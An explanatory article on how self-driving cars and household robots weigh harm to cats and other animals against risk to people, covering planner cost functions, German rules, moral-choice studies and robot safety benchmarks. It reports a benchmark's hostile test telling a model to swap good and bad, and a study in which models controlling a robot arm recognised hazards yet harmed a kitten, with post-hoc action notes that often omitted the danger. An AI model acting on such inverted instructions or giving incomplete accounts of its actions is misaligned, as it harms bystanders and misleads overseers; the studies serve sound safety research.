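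Creeping helps only a creature that can get out of the way. The woman under the Cruise car was trapped, so a slower start would still have dragged her. A warning sound before departure has the same limitation. It might also make a frightened cat hide deeper under the car, as KitKat did when Brigman approached. The sound would disturb people who live above a busy pick-up point, and street cats might soon learn to ignore it. It would be more useful to bystanders, who would know that the car was about to leave.

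Bystanders also need a way to stop the car. A passenger can reach Waymo's staff by pressing a button, but when The New York Times reported on KitKat, the only official option for people outside was to scan a QR code for a page of contact details. Nobody could do that in the moment between Brigman moving back and the car leaving. A voice link on the outside would be faster. Something similar worked after the Cruise crash, when, according to Koopman, emergency crews used the car's communication system to ask remote staff to keep it still.

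Pranksters could press a stop button on the outside of the car, and a robber could use it to trap the passengers. Anyone can already hold a robotaxi in place by standing in front of it, though, which is more dangerous for a well-meaning person than pressing a button. An operator could limit misuse by making the button work only while the car is stationary, holding the car for 15 seconds, and connecting the person who pressed it to a remote worker who can see through the cameras.

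Some of these changes would be hard for outsiders to verify, because a car that remembers a hidden cat looks the same as one that doesn't. Ahmed Banafa, a lecturer at San Jose State University, told Mission Local that when a company announces a fix, the public can't tell how much it has fixed. Operators could address this with a public test in which someone uses a string to pull a stuffed cat under a waiting robotaxi, leaves it there for 25 seconds, and then requests a ride.

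## Braking, swerving or driving on

A self-driving car that detects a cat in time may still run it over, because braking or swerving can endanger people. The car's planning software typically generates many possible movements for the next few seconds, scores each with a formula called a cost function, and carries out the one with the lowest score. It repeats this several times a second.

The part of the formula that deals with harm multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and by a weight:

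*J* = Σ *p*ᵢ × *H*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the chance that the movement harms person or animal *i*, *H*ᵢ is the severity of the harm from 0 to 1, where 1 is death, and *w*ᵢ is the weight given to harm to that person or animal. A person has a weight of 1. The full cost function also includes lost time and passenger discomfort.

### A cat ahead and a car behind

Suppose a cat is sitting in the lane and another car is following closely. If the robotaxi drives on, it will certainly kill the cat. If it brakes hard, the cat survives, but braking adds a 1% chance that the car behind hits the robotaxi and causes an injury of severity 0.1, on a scale where a person's death is 1. The expected harm is *w*, the weight of the cat's life, for driving on and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 for braking. The planner brakes if *w* is above 0.001, that is, if its designers regard the deaths of 1,000 cats as worse than the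 death of one person.

The result depends as much on the estimate of human harm as on the value of the cat. In its guidance on valuing safety measures, the US Department of Transportation counts a serious injury as about 0.1 of a death and a minor one as 0.003. If the likely injury is a mildly strained neck, the planner brakes for any *w* above 0.00003.

A real planner has more than two options. The next table adds gentle braking and a swerve into the oncoming lane, with invented risks, and gives the total score for three weights.

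| Movement | Chance of killing the cat | Expected harm to people | Score if *w* = 0.0001 | Score if *w* = 0.001 | Score if *w* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100% | 0 | **0.0001** | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Brake gently | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.00015 | **0.0006** | 0.0051 |
| Brake hard | 0% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | **0.001** |
| Swerve | 0% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The lowest score in each column is in bold. As the weight rises, the planner switches from driving on to braking gently, then to braking hard. It never swerves here, because swerving puts people in more danger than hard braking and doesn't make the cat any safer.

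Some designers would rather give humans strict priority than assign the cat a numerical value. Under strict priority, no amount of harm to animals can outweigh any harm to people. The planner compares movements by their expected harm to people and uses harm to the cat only to break ties. In the table, it drives on regardless of the cat's value. It would never brake hard for an animal while someone was following, even if braking added only a one-in-a-billion risk of injury.

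Strict priority for human safety is simple, and it protects people if the designers overvalue animals by mistake. But nobody applies it to travel, because it would forbid all driving. Working planners allow small risks to people in exchange for shorter journeys. If the same planner allows no risk to people to save a cat, its designers have in effect ranked a few seconds of a passenger's time above the cat's life.

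### Waymo's policy on animals

Hard braking can injure people even when nothing hits the car. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025 (Mogg, 2026, *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*). Aggressive braking caused most of them. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after a car braked for no known reason.

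The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026) also describes the danger of sudden braking to people behind the car. In May 2024 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Zoox because two of its test cars had braked suddenly and been hit from behind by motorcyclists, who were hurt. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking, and the regulator later closed the case. A motorcyclist is likely to be hurt more badly than someone in a car, so the planner should use a higher *H* when a motorcycle is following.

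These reports don't show how risky an average hard stop is. Waymo's test drivers cover tens of millions of miles, and nobody has published how often the cars brake hard over that distance. The 1% in the example could be far too high for a following car that keeps its distance.

Waymo's clearest public account of how it treats animals comes from David Margines, its director of product management, in the Wall Street Journal article *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024). Margines said that for large animals such as moose and deer, Waymo gives priority to "reducing injury-causing potential" for humans by manoeuvring to avoid the animal. For small ones such as chipmunks and birds, he said the software takes into account that braking or evasive action can itself be dangerous.

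Both answers are about human safety. The car tries to avoid a deer because hitting it could hurt the passengers, but it may hit a chipmunk because avoiding it could put them at risk. Margines didn't say that the cars never brake for small animals, or how much risk to people Waymo would accept to save one. Berk also raised the question of foxes, porcupines and pets, but the article includes no answer from Waymo, so it doesn't tell us how the cars respond to cats.

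Waymo does not appear to have published a more detailed policy since. In June 2025 it posted a video of a robotaxi braking suddenly as two small dogs chased a ball into the street, with children running after them. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) reports that the car braked when it detected the first dog. The video shows that a Waymo can brake hard for a small dog, but the company chose which video to post, and a dog chasing a ball is also a good sign that a child may follow. When a Waymo later hit a small dog, the company expressed regret and compared its injury record with that of human drivers. In the remarks quoted on the technology news site Slashdot, it didn't explain what the planner had weighed.

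In *Waymo hits a dog*, the No Kill Advocacy Center says it has asked for a law that would make self-driving cars brake for cats and other small animals. It quotes Singer and Tse's argument that only animals big enough to damage the car are now protected, and only by accident. The video suggests that this argument is too sweeping, but it fits what Margines said about moose and deer.

Singer told Berk that he expects programmers to favour people and their pets, and that he would accept this compromise over no concern for animals. He also wants expert advice and regulation to guide these decisions, rather than the market alone.

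### The German rules

Germany's transport minister had already appointed an Ethics Commission to consider the question. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, but nobody from an animal welfare organisation. The commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (June 2017) set out 20 rules.

When an accident is unavoidable, the seventh rule gives human life top priority. As far as the technology allows, manufacturers must program cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The ninth rule bans any distinction between possible victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, although programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable under the rule.

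The commission had doubts about giving people fixed priority over property, because damage to property, such as an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a large city, could also lead to people being hurt. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would prevent harm in most cases, whereas cars could not yet predict such consequences.

The report discusses animals in more detail than the rule does, and argues that people have a duty to protect them because they are sentient, though they don't have the same status as humans. If the car can rule out injury to people, protecting "highly developed animals" should always come before avoiding simple damage to property. In that case, a car should scrape a bollard rather than kill a dog. The commission didn't define "highly developed", which presumably includes cats but may exclude toads.

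The seventh rule doesn't specify how likely an injury to a person has to be, so taken literally it requires the robotaxi to drive over the cat, because braking might injure someone. But the commission accepted elsewhere that some risk from automated driving is unavoidable, and in discussing whether drivers may override the software it wrote, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom." If a small risk to people can be acceptable for the sake of freedom, a much smaller one should arguably sometimes be acceptable for the sake of a cat.

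Germany's ethical guidelines for self-driving cars were not binding, as Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* pointed out at the time. The minister said the cabinet had adopted them, according to The Conversation's *At last the world's first ethical guidelines for driverless cars*. Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017) reported that the ministry promised to enforce them.

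Germany wrote rules for these choices into law in 2021, when parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Section 1e requires these cars to have a system for avoiding accidents. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important each one is and give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it can't avoid endangering human lives, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

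The Act is narrower than the commission's seventh rule. It gives top priority to protecting human life, rather than to preventing every human injury, and it doesn't mention animals. It therefore seems to allow a planner to risk a strained neck to save a cat. But another German regulation forbids drivers to brake hard in front of others without a compelling reason, and courts have often held that a small animal isn't one. The owner of a robotaxi that braked hard for a cat might have to pay for part of the damage if another car hit the robotaxi.

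### What people choose for themselves

Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine project in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Each visitor to the project's website saw 13 scenes in which a car's brakes had failed, and chose which of two groups the car would kill. The scenes tested nine preferences, such as saving more lives, younger people, pedestrians crossing legally, or people instead of pets. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million decisions.

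The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Among individual characters, the cat ranked last, the criminal second to last and the dog third to last. The preference for people over pets was far weaker in a group of countries that included much of Latin America. This preference is consistent with the German rules, but the preference for sparing the young conflicts with them.

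Visitors chose to take part, and many were young men, so they don't represent the world's population. The format may also have created preferences that people don't hold strongly. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people the extra option of having the car treat both sides equally, and most chose it when the sides differed in characteristics such as age or sex.

The priority of humans over animals has held up better, at least among adults. In 2021 Matti Wilks and colleagues asked children and adults whether to save people or animals, varying the number of each. Most adults chose to save one person even over 100 dogs. Children aged five to nine often chose to save several dogs over one person, which suggests that people learn part of this priority as they grow up.

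In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues in Osnabrück had people make similar choices in a virtual car. They recruited 105 participants, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each wore a headset and drove along a suburban road until obstacles appeared out of the fog, usually one in each lane but sometimes in only one. The 17 possible obstacles included people, animals, objects and groups. Participants had either four seconds or one second to choose a lane, and they couldn't brake. The researchers excluded four participants and analysed 909 choices for each time limit.

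They tested whether a single number for each obstacle, its "value of life", could predict the choices. If two obstacles differ in value by *x*, the chance that a driver saves the more valuable one is

*P* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

leaving aside any preference for a particular lane. A boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, so the model gives the boy a 65% chance of being the one saved.

| Model | Correct predictions, four seconds | Correct predictions, one second |
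|---|---|---|
| A separate number for each of the 153 pairs | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value for each obstacle | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value for each category, such as animals | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The dog had the highest value of any animal, but the model that gave every animal the same value did almost as well, so the study is weak evidence that people rank a dog above a goat or a deer. Drivers also made more mistakes when they had less time. When one lane was empty, they hit the only obstacle 2.8% of the time with four seconds to decide and 12% with one. Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that letting an algorithm make such a decision can be much better than leaving it to a hurried driver.

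Sütfeld and colleagues also asked what a car should do if it could save a dog from almost certain death by taking a 5% risk of injuring a person. If the injury has a severity of 0.1, the planner should save the dog when its moral weight is above 0.005 of a person's. We can't tell from the study whether it is, because the study's values measure how consistently people choose one obstacle over another, not how much more they care about it. Someone who thinks a person matters more than a dog will save the person every time, whether they think the person matters ten times as much or a million times. The Moral Machine has the same limitation. To find the weight, researchers would have to vary the probability of harm, which Sütfeld and colleagues left for future work.

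In a commentary on the study, Keeling (2017) disputed its reasoning that, because moral judgements depend on context, engineers have good reason to make cars follow the judgements people make in that context. This reasoning is doubtful because, with four seconds to decide, the study's participants tended to stay in their starting lane when the obstacles had similar values, although the starting lane has no bearing on who deserves to live. In *Response*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) replied that they had examined whether virtual reality is a feasible way to assess models of moral behaviour, and that they saw the study as a contribution to the discussion.

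The headset may not have been necessary. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) compared six versions of such a test, with and without virtual reality, and found that the method had little influence on people's decisions. By contrast, *Goodness behind a wheel* argues that written dilemmas are especially sensitive to wording. Both could be right, since there are fewer ways for wording to affect the answer in a plain choice between a dog and a child than in a long story.

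### Sharing out the risk

Several researchers have built ethical principles into planners, the software that chooses a car's movements. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that estimates the risk each possible movement poses to every road user. It rejects movements above a maximum acceptable risk unless there is no alternative, then scores the rest for risk, time and comfort.

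Four principles determine the risk score. The planner tries to keep the average risk low, make the risks to different people more equal, and avoid the worst possible injury even if it is unlikely. It also gives somewhat less weight to risks that people have brought on themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes and compared it with one that took into account only the risk to its own car. The ethical planner lowered the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it raised the risk to its own passengers. But in the simulated crashes, the harm to other road users as a whole was about the same with both planners. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the principle about responsibility.

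The planner's harm scale covers only people, and a score of 0 means a collision that hurts nobody. The software might still avoid a cat as an obstacle, because it ranks movements without a collision higher. But if every movement carries some risk, the cat's death adds nothing to the score.

A large animal would still affect the score because of its mass. The planner estimates injuries from how abruptly a collision changes the car's speed. If the animal is standing still, the change is

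Δ*v* = *v* × *m*/(*M* + *m*)

where *v* is the car's speed, *M* its mass and *m* the animal's mass. For a two-tonne car at 65 mph, a 4 kg cat changes the speed by about 0.1 mph and a 400 kg moose by about 11 mph. The formula understates the danger from a moose, whose body can come through the windscreen. Even so, it reproduces Waymo's distinction between large and small animals without giving either any value of its own.

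Adding the cat as one more road user wouldn't work. The planner averages risk over the number of road users, so counting eight pigeons alongside two people would cut the influence of the human risks, relative to time and comfort, to a fifth of what it was. Under the equality principle, it would also count as unfair that the cat is in more danger than the passengers, and the planner could reduce this unfairness by endangering the passengers. A separate term for animals, using probability, severity and a weight, would avoid both problems.

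The responsibility principle makes it easier to justify braking for the cat when another car is close behind the robotaxi. A cat can't be responsible for crossing the road, but Geisslinger and colleagues hold the driver behind responsible for a rear-end collision. If that driver is the only person at risk and the planner halves the weight of the risk, it brakes for any cat with a weight above 0.0005 instead of 0.001. The discount shouldn't apply to children in the back of the following car or to the robotaxi's own passengers.

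*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising risk from the viewpoints of different road users. In principle, designers could add an animal's viewpoint, but they would still need to decide how much weight to give it relative to the others.

### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues described a planner they developed for the test cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. The planner ranks rules instead of adding their scores together. Each rule is a formula that scores how badly a movement breaks it. One possible rule measures the kinetic energy that a crash would transfer to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible. When the rules form a single ranking, the planner uses a lower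 rule only to choose between movements that tie on all the higher ones.

The company's software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated it would need about 200 to cover all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals". They put human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom, and considered almost all other priorities debatable. They wanted regulators to set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate, because they thought engineers shouldn't make such choices alone.

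A rule against hitting animals could rank below human safety but above comfort and progress. The car would then stop for a cat on an empty road, however long this delayed the passengers. If another car were close behind, it would drive on, because braking would put people at more risk, and even a small added risk breaks the higher rule a little more.

Designers can solve this by ignoring very small risks to people. If *R* is the expected harm to people and *R*₀ is a level low enough to disregard, the rule becomes

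*r* = max(0, *R* − *R*₀)

All movements with a risk below *R*₀ now tie, so the rule about animals can decide between them. Censi and colleagues use a formula of the same shape for keeping clear of parked vehicles, and their penalty falls to zero once the gap is wide enough. The table compares three planners that must either brake hard for a cat or drive on.

| Harm to people expected from braking | Weighted sum, with the cat at 0.002 | Strict priority | Strict priority above *R*₀ = 0.0001 |
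|---|---|---|---|
| None | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| 0.00003 | Brakes | Drives on | Brakes |
| 0.001 | Brakes | Drives on | Drives on |
| 0.005 | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |

The last planner seems the best choice for a public road. It protects people from any serious risk even if the designers have overvalued the cat, and a regulator could set *R*₀ and test whether cars comply with it. But small risks add up. If each stop carries a 1% chance of a minor injury, a million stops would save a million cats and cause about 10,000 minor injuries. A lower *R*₀ would reduce the risk of injury, but setting it to zero would mean running over a million cats to prevent those injuries.

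### Whether such choices are too rare to matter

Many engineers think such dilemmas are a distraction. Sütfeld and colleagues cite Johansson and Nilsson, who argued in 2016 that a self-driving car can adjust its speed so that it can always deal safely with the unexpected. On this view, a car that has to choose between two victims has already made a mistake. The German commission also wanted manufacturers to design cars so that dilemmas don't arise.

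A self-driving car will probably very rarely have to choose which of two pedestrians to hit. It will much more often have a small animal in front of it and a vehicle behind, since other vehicles are usually nearby in city traffic. Sütfeld and colleagues add that a situation unlikely for any one car becomes likely across a large fleet. They also doubt that cars can avoid every dilemma by driving cautiously, because owners might switch off a car that was too slow and other drivers might overtake it dangerously.

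A better answer to the objection is that the same weights affect ordinary driving. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes self-driving technology, told Berk that the trade-off between safety and speed affects "99% of the moral questions" about these cars. Geisslinger and colleagues similarly note that speed limits and rules on following distance already reflect an implicit judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

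For example, a robotaxi is about to pass 100 metres of parked cars. Doing so at 20 mph instead of 25 takes an extra 2.2 seconds. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the delay costs about 1.2 cents. US regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the delay is equivalent to about one billionth of a death. Suppose the chance that a cat runs out is 1 in 100,000, and that the lower speed would save it half the time. The car should then slow down if the cat's weight is above

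10⁻⁹ / (0.5 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.0002

A planner with a weight of 0.001 slows down on every such street, while one with a weight of 0.0001 does not. Neither planner faces a dilemma, but the second will kill more cats over millions of trips.

On most streets, the car would have reason to slow down even if it gave no weight to the safety of cats. If a child is 100 times less likely than a cat to run out, and the lower speed would save the child half the time, slowing down still does about 50 times as much good as the delay does harm. Protecting people conflicts with protecting animals mainly in the last second or two before a collision. Before that, the same caution usually helps both.

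Driving cautiously also makes an emergency less severe. If a cat appears 15 metres ahead and the car takes half a second to react, stopping from 25 mph requires a deceleration of 6.6 m/s², close to the limit of the brakes. From 20 mph, 3.8 m/s² is enough. Gentler braking gives the driver behind more time to react and makes the passengers less likely to hurt their necks. A planner that detects a car following too closely can therefore slow down gradually before reaching the parked cars, so that it can stop for a cat without braking hard.

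## Teaching robots by general principles and examples

A planner can weigh a cat's life against a small risk to people only if its designers thought to include cats, and designers can't foresee everything a machine might harm. Researchers have therefore also tried giving robots principles general enough to cover cases nobody listed, and letting them learn from examples of what people do.

### Where a list of forbidden acts runs out

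Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a household robot that is looking after hungry children. The fridge is empty, but the robot detects the family cat. In a talk described in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*, Russell showed the headline that might follow, "Deranged Robot Cooks Kitty for Family Dinner". The robot could do this without malfunctioning, because its task is to provide a meal and its software doesn't represent that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value.

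The family could add a rule against cooking cats, but the list of rules would never be complete. A robot that can do 1,000 things with each of 1,000 objects has a million possible actions, and many are harmful only in certain circumstances, such as closing a microwave when a cat has its head in the way.

This problem mostly doesn't arise for a robot vacuum cleaner because it can do so little. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, points out that a Roomba has no goals and only follows a procedure. It may smear a kitten's mess across the living room, but it isn't able to cook the kitten. Its designers can go through its few actions one by one, as Bendel did in LADYBIRD's decision tree.

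For more capable machines, Russell proposed a different approach in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). The robot's only purpose should be to realise human values, but it should start out uncertain what those are and learn about them from people's choices. A robot that is unsure whether the cat counts as food has a reason to ask first, and to let someone switch it off. A technique called inverse reinforcement learning infers the values that would explain people's behaviour. For example, a family that buys cat food and pays vet's bills provides strong evidence that they don't regard the cat as food.

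This protects the cat only because its family loves it, and it would not protect spiders in a home where people crush them. Russell also cautioned that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions don't always reflect their values.

### Penalising side effects

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the robot earns a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase whenever that is even slightly quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room contains many other things to damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising change in general. One version of this idea is

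*S* = *R* − *λ* × *d*(*s*, *b*)

Here *R* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the room afterwards, and *b* is the state the room would have been in if the robot had done nothing. The function *d* measures the difference between the two states, and *λ* sets how much that difference counts.

Suppose the robot earns 100 points for delivering the box and loses one point per second, and *d* is the number of objects that have moved or broken. The direct route takes 20 seconds and breaks the vase. The route around the vase takes 30 seconds. The highest score in each column is in bold.

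| Action | Objects changed | Score if *λ* = 0 | Score if *λ* = 20 | Score if *λ* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight through | 2 (box and vase) | **80** | 40 | −80 |
| Go round | 1 (box) | 70 | **50** | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase. With a moderate penalty, it goes around it, and with a heavy one, it leaves the box where it is, because moving the box also counts as a change. The method works here for any *λ* between 10 and 70, but another task would need a different range.

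Comparing the room with how it looked at the start would be simpler, but Amodei and colleagues point out that this would make the robot resist changes made by anyone else. If a cat got up from the sofa and walked to its bowl, the robot could improve its score by carrying the cat back. If the robot is instead scored against what would have happened if it had done nothing, the cat's walk doesn't lower its score, but frightening the cat off the sofa does.

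Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline for comparison. A robot that stops halfway through lifting a heavy box may drop it, and a car that does nothing at 65 mph isn't being steered. Amodei and colleagues suggest instead using a cautious course of action known to be safe. For a car, this might be slowing down and pulling over. The penalty can also discourage rescues. A robot that stops a toddler from pulling a hot pan off the stove loses points because it makes the kitchen differ from what it would otherwise have been.

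The biggest difficulty is choosing *d*. A vacuum cleaner that sucks in a crumb and a ladybird has changed two small objects, but it was only supposed to remove the crumb. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test games, emphasizes changes that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as pushing a box into a corner. That should separate the two cases, since someone can take a crumb back out of the dust bin but can't revive a ladybird. But if the robot's software records only positions and sizes, it can't distinguish the ladybird from the crumb.

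*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) concludes that the robot has to understand the value of everything around it in relation to its task. For example, knocking over a vase is acceptable when somebody's life is at stake. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that some side effects are unavoidable if the robot is to do its job. The death of dust mites in a carpet is surely one of them. A general penalty is therefore useful as a default for things that nobody has judged yet, but it doesn't replace judgements about what matters.

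### Simulating what will happen to people

A robot could also predict what is about to happen to the people around it and act to prevent harm. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested this with small wheeled robots. Robot A had to reach a goal without driving into a "hole", a 60 cm square that existed only in software. Robot H stood in for a human who couldn't see the hole and was heading straight for it.

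Every half second, a program simulated up to about 30 possible movements for robot A, each for 10 seconds ahead, and estimated the danger to both robots. In a simplified example, the danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

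If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule is to choose the action safest for the robot. Otherwise, it is to choose the one least dangerous to the human. In this example, the robot goes right and bumps into the human at low speed, which keeps her out of the hole.

On its own, robot A avoided the hole in every run. When robot H was present, A headed it off every time. The researchers then added a second stand-in human at the same distance from the hole as H. Winfield (2014) reported in a blog post that, in 33 runs, robot A saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14.

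The robot had enough time to save one of the other two, but it sometimes turned towards one, then the other, and reached neither. Winfield called this dithering. The program made a fresh choice every half second, and when both robots were in nearly equal danger, a tiny change in position could reverse the choice. He had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between them, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it.

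Even picking a robot to save at random and sticking with that choice would probably have saved one in nearly every run. Engineers can build this in by letting the planner switch only when the new option is better by a clear margin. A car that alternated between braking for a child on the left and steering round one on the right would waste the little time it had.

The experiment shows that prediction plus a short rule can produce protective behaviour that nobody scripted step by step. But the setup made robot A's task easier. A tracking system supplied everyone's position, a laptop ran the simulations, and the stand-in humans drove straight ahead unless something got in their way. A cat is much harder to simulate. Whether the robot protects people also depends on its rule, since the same system could use a rule that picked the most dangerous outcome for the human.

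### Robot constitutions

Language models let people give robots rules in plain English. A robot constitution is a list of such principles that a robot's language model must apply before the robot acts. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind used one with 53 robots in four office buildings. One model described what a robot's camera showed. A language model then proposed tasks, such as wiping a table, before reviewing them and rejecting any that broke the rules.

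The constitution begins with an edited version of Asimov's laws. Ahn and colleagues removed the clause about letting humans come to harm through inaction, because the robots could do so little. They also ranked a robot's self-protection above obedience, because people might ask for things that would damage it. A separate safety rule reads, "This robot shall not attempt tasks involving humans, animals or living things."

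This rule protects a spider as much as a child without listing either. It was not meant literally, since the worked examples given to the language model include an approved request to water a plant, which is a living thing. The rule also governs only which tasks the robot chooses, not what happens while it does them. A robot wiping a table could obey the rule and still crush a ladybird that its camera had missed.

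Ahn and colleagues tested the constitution in five scenes containing people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. With the constitution, 35 of the 50 tasks that the model proposed (70%) were safe and feasible, compared with 9 of 50 (18%) without it. When the constitution also guided the second check, 25 of the 30 tasks that passed (83%) were acceptable, but the other five should have been rejected. In more ordinary scenes, the check caught only 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks. Ahn and colleagues warn that a language model may not follow its prompt, and they also relied on force limits, a stop button and a supervisor who could see the robots.

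*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduced a much larger test called ASIMOV. Some of its questions started with photographs from robots in homes and offices. A model suggested an edit that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene. Other questions came from hospital injury reports. The score is how often the tested model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable.

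The same process produced rules, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A model merged these rules into constitutions. It then amended them by generating a case where each rule would fail and rewriting the rule to cover that case. The table shows some results for the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the hostile test, the researchers told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

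| Constitution | Ordinary test | Hostile test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In the ordinary test, the longest constitution improved the score by only about four percentage points. It has nearly 300,000 characters, too many for a robot to process quickly or for most people to read. The constitutions made much more difference in the hostile test, which suggests that detailed rules are mainly a safeguard against a model's bad judgement.

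General rules also need interpreting. In a live demonstration, the model rejected using a knife on a hand under the rule "I should avoid harming living things". It rejected cutting an egg under the same rule, and cutting a banana under another rule that protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana case a failure of common sense, but the egg case a moral question on which people disagree. Most eggs from shops are unfertilised, so it is also doubtful that the egg was a living thing.

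*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark that includes video. On average, the best models of the time identified the likely injury in 92% of written scenarios. On videos, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy was 27 percentage points lower and GPT-5's was 40 points lower. The researchers also asked models to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by about 0.75 seconds on average. In that time, a robot vacuum cleaner moves about 22 cm, but a car at 25 mph travels more than 8 metres.

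The newest version, announced in July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's latest model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. Neither announcement mentions animals.

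### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

A robot can correctly answer a question about a hazard and still cause harm. In *Look Before You Jump In* (November 2026), Chang, Yang and colleagues had twelve models control a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. The possible victims included a baby, a human hand, a kitten and a puppy. In one scene, the model was told to close a microwave while a cat was in the path of the door. When asked, GPT-6 Astra answered that this was risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat.

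The table gives results for six of the models across all the hazardous scenes. In the remaining episodes, the robot failed at the task for other reasons.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |
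| Kimi K3 | 88% | 7% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 8% | 70% |

The model wrote a short note about each action after taking it. In 49% of the harmful episodes, the notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In another 26%, they mentioned one of them, often only as a place to put something, but did not indicate any danger. In 16%, the model noted a danger but went ahead anyway. Because the model wrote the notes after making its decisions, they may not reveal what caused those decisions.

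The models did not treat animals much worse than people. The rate of harm was between 32% and 39% for all four kinds of victim. Among the types of scene, the rate was highest, at 61%, in the poisoning scenes, where the robot might put medicine within reach of a baby or a kitten. Reminding the models in one sentence that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut the overall rate of harm from 37% to 30%.

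These results come from a simulator, and the only safe response in the hazardous scenes was to refuse, whereas a real robot could wait for the cat to move. But the gap between the second and fourth columns of the table suggests a simple improvement. If a separate copy of GPT-6 Luna checked each instruction first and blocked any it called risky, the robot could cause harm in at most about 4% of these episodes instead of 63%. The robot would be useless, though, if the checker also blocked harmless instructions, such as closing an ordinary microwave.

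Sermanet and colleagues recommend a separate "safety brain" of this kind. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-level system that monitors a household robot in real time. Such checks suit a slow robot better than a car, which travels much farther while the check runs.

### Learning to drive from people

Chang and colleagues also tested robot models that learn by imitating demonstrations. This training doesn't teach them to decline a task. One of them, π0.5, caused harm in 19% of the hazardous episodes. After further training on demonstrations that contained no hazards, it became better at the tasks and caused harm in 35%.

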